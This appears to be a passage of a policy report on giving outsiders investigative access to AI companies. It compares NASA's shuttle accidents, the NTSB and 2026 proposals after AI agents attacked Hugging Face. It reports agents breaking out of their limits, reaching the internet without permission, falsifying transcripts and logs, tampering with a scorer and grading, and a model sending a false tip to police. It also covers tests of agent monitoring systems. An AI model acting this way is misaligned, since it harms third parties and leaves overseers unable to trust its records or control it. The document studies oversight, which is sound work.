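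The panel would have used its time better by reading a random sample. If one file in ten left out serious contrary evidence, a sample of 50 would contain about five such files, and the chance of finding at least one would be over 99%. The chance that the sample included the file on one particular joint would be about 2%. Early access is therefore a good way to discover that an organisation's safety paperwork is unreliable, but it is unlikely to identify the part that will fail next.

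### Dissent and lawsuits

Organisations often argue that staff will stop writing frankly if outsiders can read what they write. Engineers may raise fewer doubts by email, or raise them only in conversation, which leaves investigators less to find. Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from reporting incidents and can also make them reluctant to open their internal files.

After an accident, a company has less reason to withhold internal information. Lawsuits are likely whatever it does, and silence starts to look like concealment. This may help explain why companies that normally guard their internal messages hand some of them over in a crisis.

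Keeping files closed did not protect frank discussion at NASA, though. During Columbia's last flight, engineers at two NASA centres emailed each other about their fears for the wing, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that these concerns never reached the mission's managers. Their rank and distance from those managers kept the engineers from speaking up, even though NASA had an anonymous system for reporting safety concerns.

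The board contrasted NASA with Naval Reactors, the programme that runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion. Contractors there must put technical recommendations into formal letters that other experts have reviewed. The programme also records the reasoning behind every technical requirement and insists on hearing minority opinions. If nobody disagrees, managers must do the critical examination themselves. By the time of the board's report, the nuclear navy had completed more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

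This is good evidence that people can disagree in writing when their managers expect it. It is weaker evidence about outside access, because Naval Reactors is a secretive military programme whose staff do not expect their letters to be published. The fear of silencing people is therefore reasonable, but it supports limiting publication more than denying investigators any access. The Columbia board, for example, held confidential interviews. Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk separately, as they have by barring the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

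### Warnings that looked ordinary

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the Challenger launch for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that following them had led to the wrong decision. She had expected to find managers breaking the rules under pressure to launch.

Vaughan called what happened the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found O-ring damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it and decided the joint was still safe enough to fly. The shuttle then flew safely, so they came to expect the damage, and slightly worse damage on a later flight seemed like a small step. According to the House Committee on Science and Technology, NASA and Thiokol took one such step on 8 March 1984, when they accepted an "allowable degree of erosion" in seals that hot gas was never supposed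 to reach.

In Vaughan's account, the warnings were hard to read at the time. Some were mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with it. Others were weak or ambiguous, and some came so often that they became routine. A National Research Council figure shows how easily this could happen. Before Challenger, parts in the most critical category had failed 56 times in flight on the shuttle orbiter. None of those failures led to the worst-case disaster in NASA's analysis, so a reviewer who warned of it after each failure would have been wrong every time.

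According to Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003), the Columbia board studied the normalisation of deviance in both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Over 22 years, the shuttle's managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Foam had hit one of the boosters in October 2002, but managers did not discuss the strike when they reviewed Columbia's readiness to fly.

Hindsight bias is a further reason for caution about what earlier access would have achieved. People tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it happened. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about obscure historical events and judge how likely various outcomes had been. Those he had told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

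Anyone reading the O-ring records today knows which of the thousands of critical items mattered, so the memos about that one stand out from the rest. The House Committee on Science and Technology conceded that it is "always a simple task to find fault with someone else's work", particularly after an accident.

Not everyone thinks hindsight explains much here. At a hearing published as *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (House Committee on Science, 2004), committee chairman Sherwood Boehlert said Columbia was "not even close" to a case in which people could see the problems only afterwards. The fairest test is what people wrote or said before they knew the outcome, and some of that evidence supports him. Thiokol's engineers opposed the Challenger launch the night before. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of its mission management team wrote in an email that NASA's reasoning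 for continuing to fly after the October foam strike was "lousy".

The House Committee on Science and Technology also disagreed with the Rogers Commission about how far knowledge of the joint problem had spread. It found that information about the flaws was widely available and had reached every level of shuttle management, including through a detailed briefing at headquarters. The committee considered years of poor technical decisions the main failure and poor communication a lesser one. It added that NASA circulated so much information, and did so little to sort it by importance, that people struggled to pick out what mattered.

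If the committee was right, a standing panel with full access in 1985 could have read the same material as NASA's managers and reached the same conclusion. As outsiders, its members would have had the advantage of not having approved the earlier flights, but they would still have been reading documents that described the erosion as acceptable. They might have learned more from talking to Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had warned his own managers in writing that July, than from the files. Both accidents might still have happened, because NASA could have ignored the panel.

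### Late to grant, late to ask or useful only late?

People who say that deep access comes after a disaster may mean that organisations grant it late, that outsiders ask for it late, or that it is of little use before then. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

AI companies seem to grant their deepest access to accident records late, as OpenAI did with its transcripts. METR's spring study shows that companies will sometimes give outsiders access earlier, but only on negotiated terms. The evidence about NASA is weaker, because accounts of its standing panel before the Challenger and Columbia accidents don't describe NASA refusing a request.

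In NASA's case, there is better evidence that outsiders asked for access late. Congress funded the shuttle and could issue subpoenas but, by its own committee's account, did not look hard enough while the flights were succeeding. Delays in asking for access and in granting it can also reinforce each other. An organisation that nobody questions never has to refuse, and outsiders who expect a refusal may not ask.

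The claim that access is useful only late is the weakest of the three. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts that several reviews identified serious problems at NASA before the Columbia disaster. Congress's auditors reported in 1990 that NASA had no independent and effective safety organisation. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned about deferred safety upgrades and pressure from the space station's schedule. The task force also wanted an independent safety office to hold one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch, so that the office could stop any flight.

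These reviews described many of the organisational failings that allowed the loss of Columbia in time for NASA to act, although none predicted that foam would break the wing, and more access would probably not have changed that. The auditors' main proposal in 1990 was to fund the safety offices centrally, so that their money would not come from the programmes they were checking. NASA had still not done this when Columbia was lost 13 years later.

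## Proposals for a body to investigate AI incidents

After the break-in at Hugging Face, researchers, lawyers, senators and an AI company's chief executive proposed new ways for outsiders to examine AI companies. Several want an "NTSB for AI", but the plans would create quite different bodies. An investigator finds out why something went wrong, an auditor checks whether a company follows a written standard or its own promises, and a licensing agency decides whether the company may train or release a model. Few of the 2026 proposals would create an investigator. Most of the plans that would allow action before any harm occurs rely on auditors or licences.

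Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. Any that remain unfinished when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them to try again.

### Earlier attempts

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in a 2016 article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that independent experts should review important algorithms in advance, monitor them in use and analyse their failures. He later proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board to do this. Unlike several later proposals, his included work before an accident.

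In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a brief on AI accidents. OODA Loop's *Is it Time for an “AI NTSB”?* (2023) referred to that brief and suggested that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, might already serve as an NTSB for AI. But the people who run the database cannot make a company explain why a failure happened.

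The United States briefly had a board to investigate major hacks. President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year with members from government and private companies. The board had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it published a harsh report on Microsoft, concluding that the company could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into US officials' email.

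The Biden administration asked Congress to write the cyber board into law and let it issue subpoenas, but Congress had not done so when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Within days the department dismissed every member, during the board's inquiry into Chinese hacking of American phone networks. The board existed only by executive order, so an administration that disliked it could dismiss its members without Congress. NASA's standing panel has weak powers, but a statute requires NASA to have one.

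### An NTSB for AI

Two writers, Arnold and Llerena, made the clearest call for a true investigator in early September 2026. They wanted a new federal agency, modelled on the NTSB, that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). The article included a warning against relying on luck instead of law.

Mackenzie Arnold directs US policy work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group. At an event in Washington on 24 August, Arnold said that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient", according to LawAI (2026). Arnold asked for mandatory reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use their models internally. The last request matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

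Some governments can already compel AI companies to produce records after an incident, as the FTC and California have done. Alabama also subpoenaed OpenAI, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the state wanted all documents on the attack, details of every employee involved in training the model, and the names of anyone who had raised concerns beforehand. A safety investigator would also want to talk to those people, but they may speak less freely to a state that could sue their employer. This is one reason to have a separate agency whose only job is to find causes.

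An earlier academic plan, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), would give the investigator more power than the NTSB has. It groups advanced AI with nuclear power, aviation and some biological research as "security-critical" sectors. After an incident, a government agency could examine the company's models and documents to find the cause, then order changes to its security. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and regulators ignored its advice on cockpit traffic warnings for two decades, so the power to order them would be an improvement. But the regime would cover AI systems only after deployment. Depending on how the law defined "deployment", it might have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

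Other groups wanted a single inquiry instead of a permanent agency. On 31 July more than 40 organisations and several academics signed Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). They asked Congress to investigate immediately and to consider whether AI testing needs independent oversight, but did not say what form it should take. Baird wanted a temporary commission of members of Congress, former officials, AI developers and independent experts, with a first report after six months. The commission would study what government should do about AI in general rather than reconstruct particular failures, and Baird did not ask for it to have subpoena power.

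States could also investigate AI incidents themselves. The Aspen Policy Academy, which trains people in policy work, has designed a standard procedure for Utah's AI office to investigate AI mistakes and harms. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes it as a guide for state officials, so it would not by itself give them any new right to obtain records.

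### What METR asked for

METR published its proposal on 28 July 2026, the day before OpenAI agreed to let it investigate. The proposal gives more detail than the other plans about what investigators need to see, and it does not depend on a new law. Under the proposal, AI companies would track incidents in which agents defied their users or developers, and outside researchers would lead or at least closely review the investigations of the worst incidents.

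The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out the access that METR wants for these researchers. They would be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview staff;
- use an AI system to search the training data for similar incidents.

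Searching the training data could show whether a company had accidentally taught the behaviour. If an agent broke out of a test to find the answers, for example, investigators could have an AI system label every practice task on which the model had tried something similar, then check how often the model was rewarded for it. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers retrain the model without part of its training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. These tests would give much stronger evidence of a cause than a search, but retraining a large model is expensive, so investigators could probably afford only a few.

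METR's investigators would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests starting with narrower inquiries to get the basic facts to the public sooner.

In August OpenAI gave METR and Redwood roughly half of the items on METR's list, but not the main model or the training data. As a result, they could not explain what caused the behaviour, and METR had no way to make OpenAI provide the rest. A law requiring access to everything on METR's list would fix this.

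Money is less of an obstacle than it might seem, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Security could be a bigger obstacle. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An investigator that kept several companies' transcripts and unreleased models would be a very attractive target, so any law that gives it access would also have to require it to protect what it collects.

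### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, came out on 18 September 2026. It mainly proposes changes to the reporting laws that US states and the EU already have. Kara wants policymakers to:

1. make companies report near misses as well as harm;
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
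4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly;
7. make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The recommendation on near misses would change the most, because an investigation would no longer have to wait until someone was hurt. A law would need to define near misses carefully, though. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as any event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. Lawyers could argue over whether almost any software error meets that definition. According to the same paper, there was not yet an agreed definition of an AI "incident" either.

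Better attribution would help outsiders start an inquiry without waiting for the company. Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. In September Senator Richard Blumenthal cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had written over several weeks on an abandoned German website (Blumenthal (2026)). The researchers could connect the posts to a company because the agents had named it. Other agents may not name their company, and some could name the wrong one.

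Kara's recommendations also depend on one another. Safe harbor would make companies more willing to report, and preserved data would give investigators something to examine. If companies had to report near misses but no one investigated them, a regulator could end up with many reports written entirely by the companies.

### Keeping the evidence

State laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of advanced AI to report certain incidents. But LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. A company could report an incident on time, delete the transcripts the next day under its normal routine and still satisfy the reporting rule, though other laws might forbid the deletion if a lawsuit were likely.

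Aviation has long had a rule that closes this gap. eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* requires an aircraft's operator to preserve the evidence, as far as possible, after any accident or incident it must report. The rest of the rule, given in FindLaw's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*, requires the operator to keep all records, internal documents and memoranda about the event until the NTSB allows otherwise. The operator may move wreckage to free someone who is trapped, prevent further damage or protect the public, but should make sketches, notes and photographs of the original positions if possible.

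That exception would suit AI quite well. A company with rogue agents loose on its systems has to stop them, just as a rescue crew has to cut into a fuselage. A similar rule would let the company stop the agents but require it to copy their transcripts, the state of their computers and the exact version of the model, before the shutdown if possible. Under this rule, OpenAI could still have locked away the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but it would have had to keep the model in a form investigators could use.

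Storage would cost little in most cases. The estimates below assume that a token takes up about four bytes as plain text and that an average transcript is 1 million tokens long.

- The 1,300 transcripts that METR and Redwood received would take up about 5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.
- Transcripts from a test with 50,000 agents would take up about 200 gigabytes.
- A model with 1 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up about 2 terabytes, or one ordinary hard drive.

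Complete copies of the computers the agents used would be far larger, and saving customers' conversations would raise serious privacy problems. A sensible rule might therefore require companies to save records of internal tests routinely, but customers' data only after a particular incident. An AI version would also share a weakness of the aviation rule, which applies only to events that the operator has to report. A company that decides an event is not reportable has no duty under the rule to save anything.

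Companies also have to stop agents from altering the evidence, as some did at OpenAI. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools they use to observe their agents as carefully as their most critical security systems. A bill in Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would address part of this. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for running agents securely, including tamper-proof logs of what they do. Organisations would also keep a continuous inventory of their agents. Federal civilian agencies would apply the standards, but for private companies the bill describes guidelines and best practices, which are weaker than a duty to keep evidence.

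Some of the evidence an investigation needs may never be recorded. Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September, as "less monitorable", and that safety researchers thought technical changes to its chain of thought could make a repeat of the Hugging Face investigation harder. He asked OpenAI whether it had assessed the effect on record-keeping. The Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out why the agents acted as they did. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, even a perfect preservation rule would save a record of what the model did but much less about why. None of the preservation proposals would require a company to build models that leave readable records.

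### Auditors

The main bill for auditing AI companies is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the break-in, but they had not written it in response. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, traces the bill to a 269-page draft from about seven weeks earlier. The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

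The act would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)). Larger developers would have more duties. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* lists registration, a published safety framework and annual outside audits. BillTrack50 adds that the largest developers would face ongoing assessments by federally licensed "independent verification organizations".

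Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds of reportable incident need not involve harm. The bill goes further than California's law on this point.

The auditors' access is harder to judge. According to a summary of the June draft quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, they would have "sufficient access to company materials" and would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If a company and its auditor disagreed about what was sufficient, somebody else would have to decide. Each large developer would also "retain" its own auditor, according to the summary. An auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason to be lenient, though the risk of losing its licence gives it a reason to be strict.

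States have moved faster. Illinois now requires an annual independent audit of the largest developers, and California's legislature passed two more AI bills in August, AB 1405 and SB 813. The FRONTIER Act could undo some of this work, because it would override state laws that impose new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the override as a way to avoid a patchwork of rules. The Public Citizen letter urged Congress to leave states free to adopt stronger protections.

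Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants an independent board, rather than a government agency, to write safety standards, and a corps of auditors to check that each company meets them. He argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter in June 2026, the president controls every federal agency except the Federal Reserve, so any new AI regulator would answer to the White House (Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). That would also apply to a new investigator modeled on the NTSB.

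His model is the accounting profession, which set up an international standards committee in 1973. He describes the committee as a club for its first quarter century. In 2001 the board that writes the standards became separate from the industry. Its members now work full-time, give up their links to firms and draw salaries from a foundation they do not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

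Gadinis also thinks AI companies already have much of what auditors would need. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including 450 in the past year. An auditor could sample those cases and check whether Microsoft followed its own rules.

The accounting example also shows how much his plan depends on government backing. He says the committee reformed because the US Securities and Exchange Commission would not otherwise recognise its rules, and an AI standards board would need a regulator to apply similar pressure. Even a very good audit is narrower in scope than an investigation. Auditors could confirm that OpenAI had followed its procedure for testing agents without learning why 700 of the agents joined an attack.

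### Licences and emergency powers

In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Blumenthal called for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing and oversight" of the kind that would be required by the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill he and Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a year earlier. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy that developers of advanced AI would have to join. The department could demand a system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a system without complying, and the penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

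These provisions make the bill closer to licensing than to auditing, and they provide some of the strongest access of any proposal, well before an accident. CSET's *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* describes a similar, earlier framework from the bill's sponsors, which in September 2023 called for an independent body to license companies that build powerful or high-risk AI. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* combines licensing and auditing. It proposes that a government body license every frontier model based on mandatory audits by approved independent agencies.

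Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined another plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike most licensing plans, his plan would cover models during training, before anyone decides whether to release them.

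Some evidence suggests that outside evaluators working at a company can find things its staff have missed. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI invited them, so this doesn't show what an evaluator could learn at a company that was trying to hide something.

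Anthropic's draft bill was more cautious. Politico published it on 16 October, a month before Amodei's outline. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, and that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would already need good evidence about the model to do this. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

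The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order, without going to court first, to suspend or restrict a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California's law.

The AI Kill Switch Act concentrates on shutting models down. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, to give the federal government clear authority over rogue models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026)). The power to stop a model is different from the power to find out what it has been doing. A shutdown could destroy evidence unless the order also required preserving it.

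Gadinis mentions three more plans, all of which would give federal officials new powers. Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release. The Treasury wants an industry regulator that reports to a Treasury official, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet agency is in place.

### The proposals compared

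The table compares the main proposals on the six questions about access. "Open" means that summaries and press accounts of a proposal do not settle the question.

| Proposal | Who chooses the documents? | Can anyone punish a refusal? | Can it interview staff? | Can it run the model? | Who controls publication? | When does the right begin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal investigator (Arnold and Llerena) | The agency | Yes, it could compel documents | Yes, it could compel testimony | Open | Open | On the NTSB model, mostly after an incident |
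| Investigator with power to order changes (*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*) | The agency | Yes, the regime would be mandatory | Open | Yes | Open | After an incident with a deployed system |
| Outside researchers (METR) | The researchers, from complete transcripts and training data | No | Yes, if the company agrees | Yes, every model involved | Open | After a serious incident |
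| Stronger reporting laws (GovAI) | Open, but the law would say what companies must keep | Open | Open | Open | Open, but the industry would share lessons | After a serious incident or near miss |
| Licensed auditors (FRONTIER Act) | Open, beyond "sufficient access" in the June draft | Yes, the government could enforce the act | Open | Open | Auditors report to the government | At any time, for the largest developers |
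| Standards board and auditors (Gadinis) | Auditors, following a written standard | Open | Open | Open | Open | At any time |
| Energy Department testing (Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act) | The department | Yes, with fines and a ban on release | Open | Yes | Open | Before release |
| Evaluators inside laboratories (Amodei) | Open | Open, though the government could block training | Open, though evaluators would work near staff | Yes, through outside testing | Open | Before and during training |
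| Anthropic's draft bill | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Before harm, but a court must agree to block a model |

Only the federal investigator and METR's researchers are clearly allowed to interview staff. The lack of a clear right to interview is a serious gap in the other plans, because some of the most important evidence about Challenger came from an engineer who spoke up, and the Columbia board depended on confidential interviews. Almost all the plans also leave unsettled who controls publication, even though OpenAI's power to remove material was one of the main limits on METR and Redwood's report.

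Most proposals for investigators would give them deep access after something has gone wrong, while most proposals for earlier oversight involve checking compliance or testing models. GovAI's brief comes closest to combining deep access with an earlier start, because a near miss would be enough to trigger an independent investigation. Lawmakers could also combine the two directly by letting a permanent investigator open an inquiry without an incident, as the NTSB already can in transport.

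### Would anyone have looked in May?

OpenAI had a warning more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's account says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The team did not understand the implications at the time. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity tests in July.

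An investigator that acts only after harm occurs would have done nothing in May. A duty to report near misses during testing, which GovAI recommends, could have brought the episode to a regulator's attention. With a 72-hour deadline like the FRONTIER Act's, the report would have arrived by early June, at least five weeks before the attack began on 11 July. That would have been enough time for the quick inquiry METR suggests, but perhaps not for a full one.

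But the report would have come from people who did not realise what they had seen. They might have described it as a minor fault in a shared service, or decided it was not a near miss. An annual audit would have caught the problem only if the auditors had happened to arrive in those weeks and read the right logs.

An evaluator working inside OpenAI would have had a better chance, because she could have heard about the message board from the team that found it and asked to see the agents' other posts. She would still have needed permission to read those posts, and someone with the authority to delay the July tests if they worried her.

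## Arguments for and against investigative powers before an accident

An investigator with a right to read OpenAI's logs in May 2026 might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face that July. The same right would also bring outsiders into companies where nothing is wrong, so it needs more support than one missed warning. The argument for it depends on five claims:

1. People learn from an accident only if they survive it, notice it and can trace its cause.
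2. Some AI failures may not meet those conditions.
3. Company records contain warning signs of such failures, and an outside body could find them.
4. Someone would act on what the body found.
5. The costs are bearable.

### Accidents that nobody can learn from

An industry that mostly waits for accidents before it learns needs to survive them, notice them and trace their causes. The Challenger disaster met all three conditions. NASA was still able to change afterward, the accident happened in front of television cameras, and searchers recovered the failed joint. People also learn from tests and near misses, so not all learning depends on these conditions.

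AI companies can be slow to notice failures. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the hack. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that the incident had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Anthropic took about two months to discover that a model had sent a false tip to the police. People eventually noticed both failures, but no one can count the failures that remain undetected.

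Tracing a failure can also be difficult. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell whose agent had attacked it. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that had other agents explore three ways of fooling the scorer: replacing the target program, interfering with the grading, and tampering with transcripts and logs. The falsified entries they found were small experiments, but a more skilled attempt could leave investigators with a clear but false record.

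There can be no past example of an AI failure that nobody survived, so that part of the argument depends on forecasts. Some come from people who know the systems well. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a memo by OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who warn that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The article adds that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. These forecasts deserve weight, but insiders can overestimate or underestimate the risks of their own technology.

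### What an early investigator might save

Suppose an AI company's systems have one dangerous flaw. An early investigator has a 50% chance of finding it before it does harm, and if she misses it, she never finds it. If people notice an accident, they fix the flaw and the accident happens only once, but an unnoticed accident can happen again every year. These figures are invented.

| Kind of failure | Chance each year | Loss each time | Expected loss over ten years | Expected saving from the investigator |
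|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable and noticed | 20% | $1 billion | $0.89 billion | $0.45 billion |
| Survivable but unnoticed | 20% | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Unsurvivable | 0.1% | $10 trillion | About $100 billion | About $50 billion |

If the investigator and her staff cost $50 million a year, they cost $500 million over the decade. That is slightly more than they save if everyone notices the accident, so it would be cheaper to wait for the accident and then fix the flaw. A 60% chance of finding the flaw would reverse this result. If nobody notices the same accident, the investigator and her staff save more than twice as much.

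The saving for the unsurvivable failure is about 100 times the cost. Even with a 1% chance of finding the flaw, the investigator would save about $1 billion, twice what she costs. But the result depends almost entirely on the chance of disaster. If that were one in 100,000 a year instead of one in 1,000, an investigator with a 50% chance of finding the flaw would only break even. Nobody has the accident data to tell which figure is closer, so two careful people could do this calculation and reach opposite conclusions.

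The case for investigative powers before an accident is stronger when it is based on unnoticed failures, because the only assumption required is that some harm goes unseen and repeats.

### Warning signs in the records

Many failures leave warnings, such as NASA's O-ring reports and the message board that a team at OpenAI saw in May. Even people inside the organisations found it hard to recognise what these warnings meant.

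Outsiders with good access can have the same problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the public version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

The failures that most justify investigative powers before an accident may also leave the poorest records. A gradual problem like O-ring erosion produces years of paperwork, but a model that deceived its developers well could leave transcripts that look normal, and a new model could have a dangerous ability that no earlier model had. The best reply is that models' early attempts at deception may be clumsy, as when OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts, so an investigator who looks now may catch them.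 That is a good reason to start soon, but a weaker reason to expect the same methods to work once models deceive more skillfully.

### Would anyone act?

The record of such warnings and requests is discouraging. The NTSB asked for better cockpit traffic warnings for two decades, and the US Energy Department has left its nuclear safety board's letters unanswered. Appeals from AI companies have done no better so far. VandeHei and Allen note that 11 weeks after Dario Amodei of Anthropic first called for the industry to slow down, Congress had passed no new laws on the subject.

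A duty to test models does not solve this problem if the tester cannot delay a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate advanced models before release. The centre could not block a model, and developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be binding only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to carry it out. Fortune (2026) reported in May that it was unclear whether the centre had the funding and authority for its mission.

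Findings can have consequences even without a government order. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers struggle to cover catastrophic AI risks because they have no trusted outside assessment, and that independent evaluation would let them do so. An insurer that read a bad report could raise the company's premium the next month. Companies also sometimes slow down by choice. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks.

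The fourth claim is probably true of only some findings. A cheap fix to a monitoring system would meet little resistance, but advice to stop training a valuable model would meet a lot. So a body that can only advise should at least have a right to a public answer by a fixed date, as the nuclear safety board does by law when it makes a formal recommendation.

### The price

*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of capacity. That averages at least $200 million a year from each company, or at least four times the budget invented for the investigator above. A large AI company can evidently afford outside scrutiny on that scale.

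The harm from delay is harder to estimate. A company that pauses for an inquiry may fall behind a rival that does not, which is one reason to apply the same rule to every large developer. A public body would also compete with these companies for people who understand the models, and it probably would not match the companies' pay.

### Judging its own review

Suppose an agency reads OpenAI's logs in June, finds nothing alarming and lets testing continue. In July the agents attack Hugging Face. If the same agency investigates the attack, its own review may be one of the causes, and its staff have a strong reason to look for other causes instead.

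The NTSB at first belonged to the same department as the bodies that wrote and enforced the safety rules. Congress separated it in 1974, stating in the law that the board had to be free to criticise other agencies and their officials, and that no agency could do this properly unless it was totally separate from them.

METR has already come close to this conflict, because it investigated the break-in only months after studying OpenAI's internal agents. Its spring report had warned of such behaviour, so the break-in did not embarrass METR. If that report had been reassuring, the summer team would have been in a much more awkward position.

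The conflict is serious for a body that approves releases and milder for one that only gives advice, because an adviser is not responsible for the decision. Separating reviewers from investigators removes most of the conflict. But it also leaves the investigators knowing less about the company, so a law should let them see the reviewers' notes.

### Evaluators who grow too close

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. These rules cover financial ties, but evaluators can also lose their independence through personal ones. Someone who has lunch with the safety team every day for a year may come to share its assumptions, or may not want to get a friend into trouble.

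After only six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues felt a related pressure to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. Permanent evaluators could feel this pressure more strongly.

It would help to limit how long an evaluator can stay at one company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and to have someone other than the company choose the evaluator. The Decoder describes a proposal by Anthropic for a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one. But when Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it acknowledged that there was still no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has an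 interest in the industry's reputation even if it owns no Anthropic shares.

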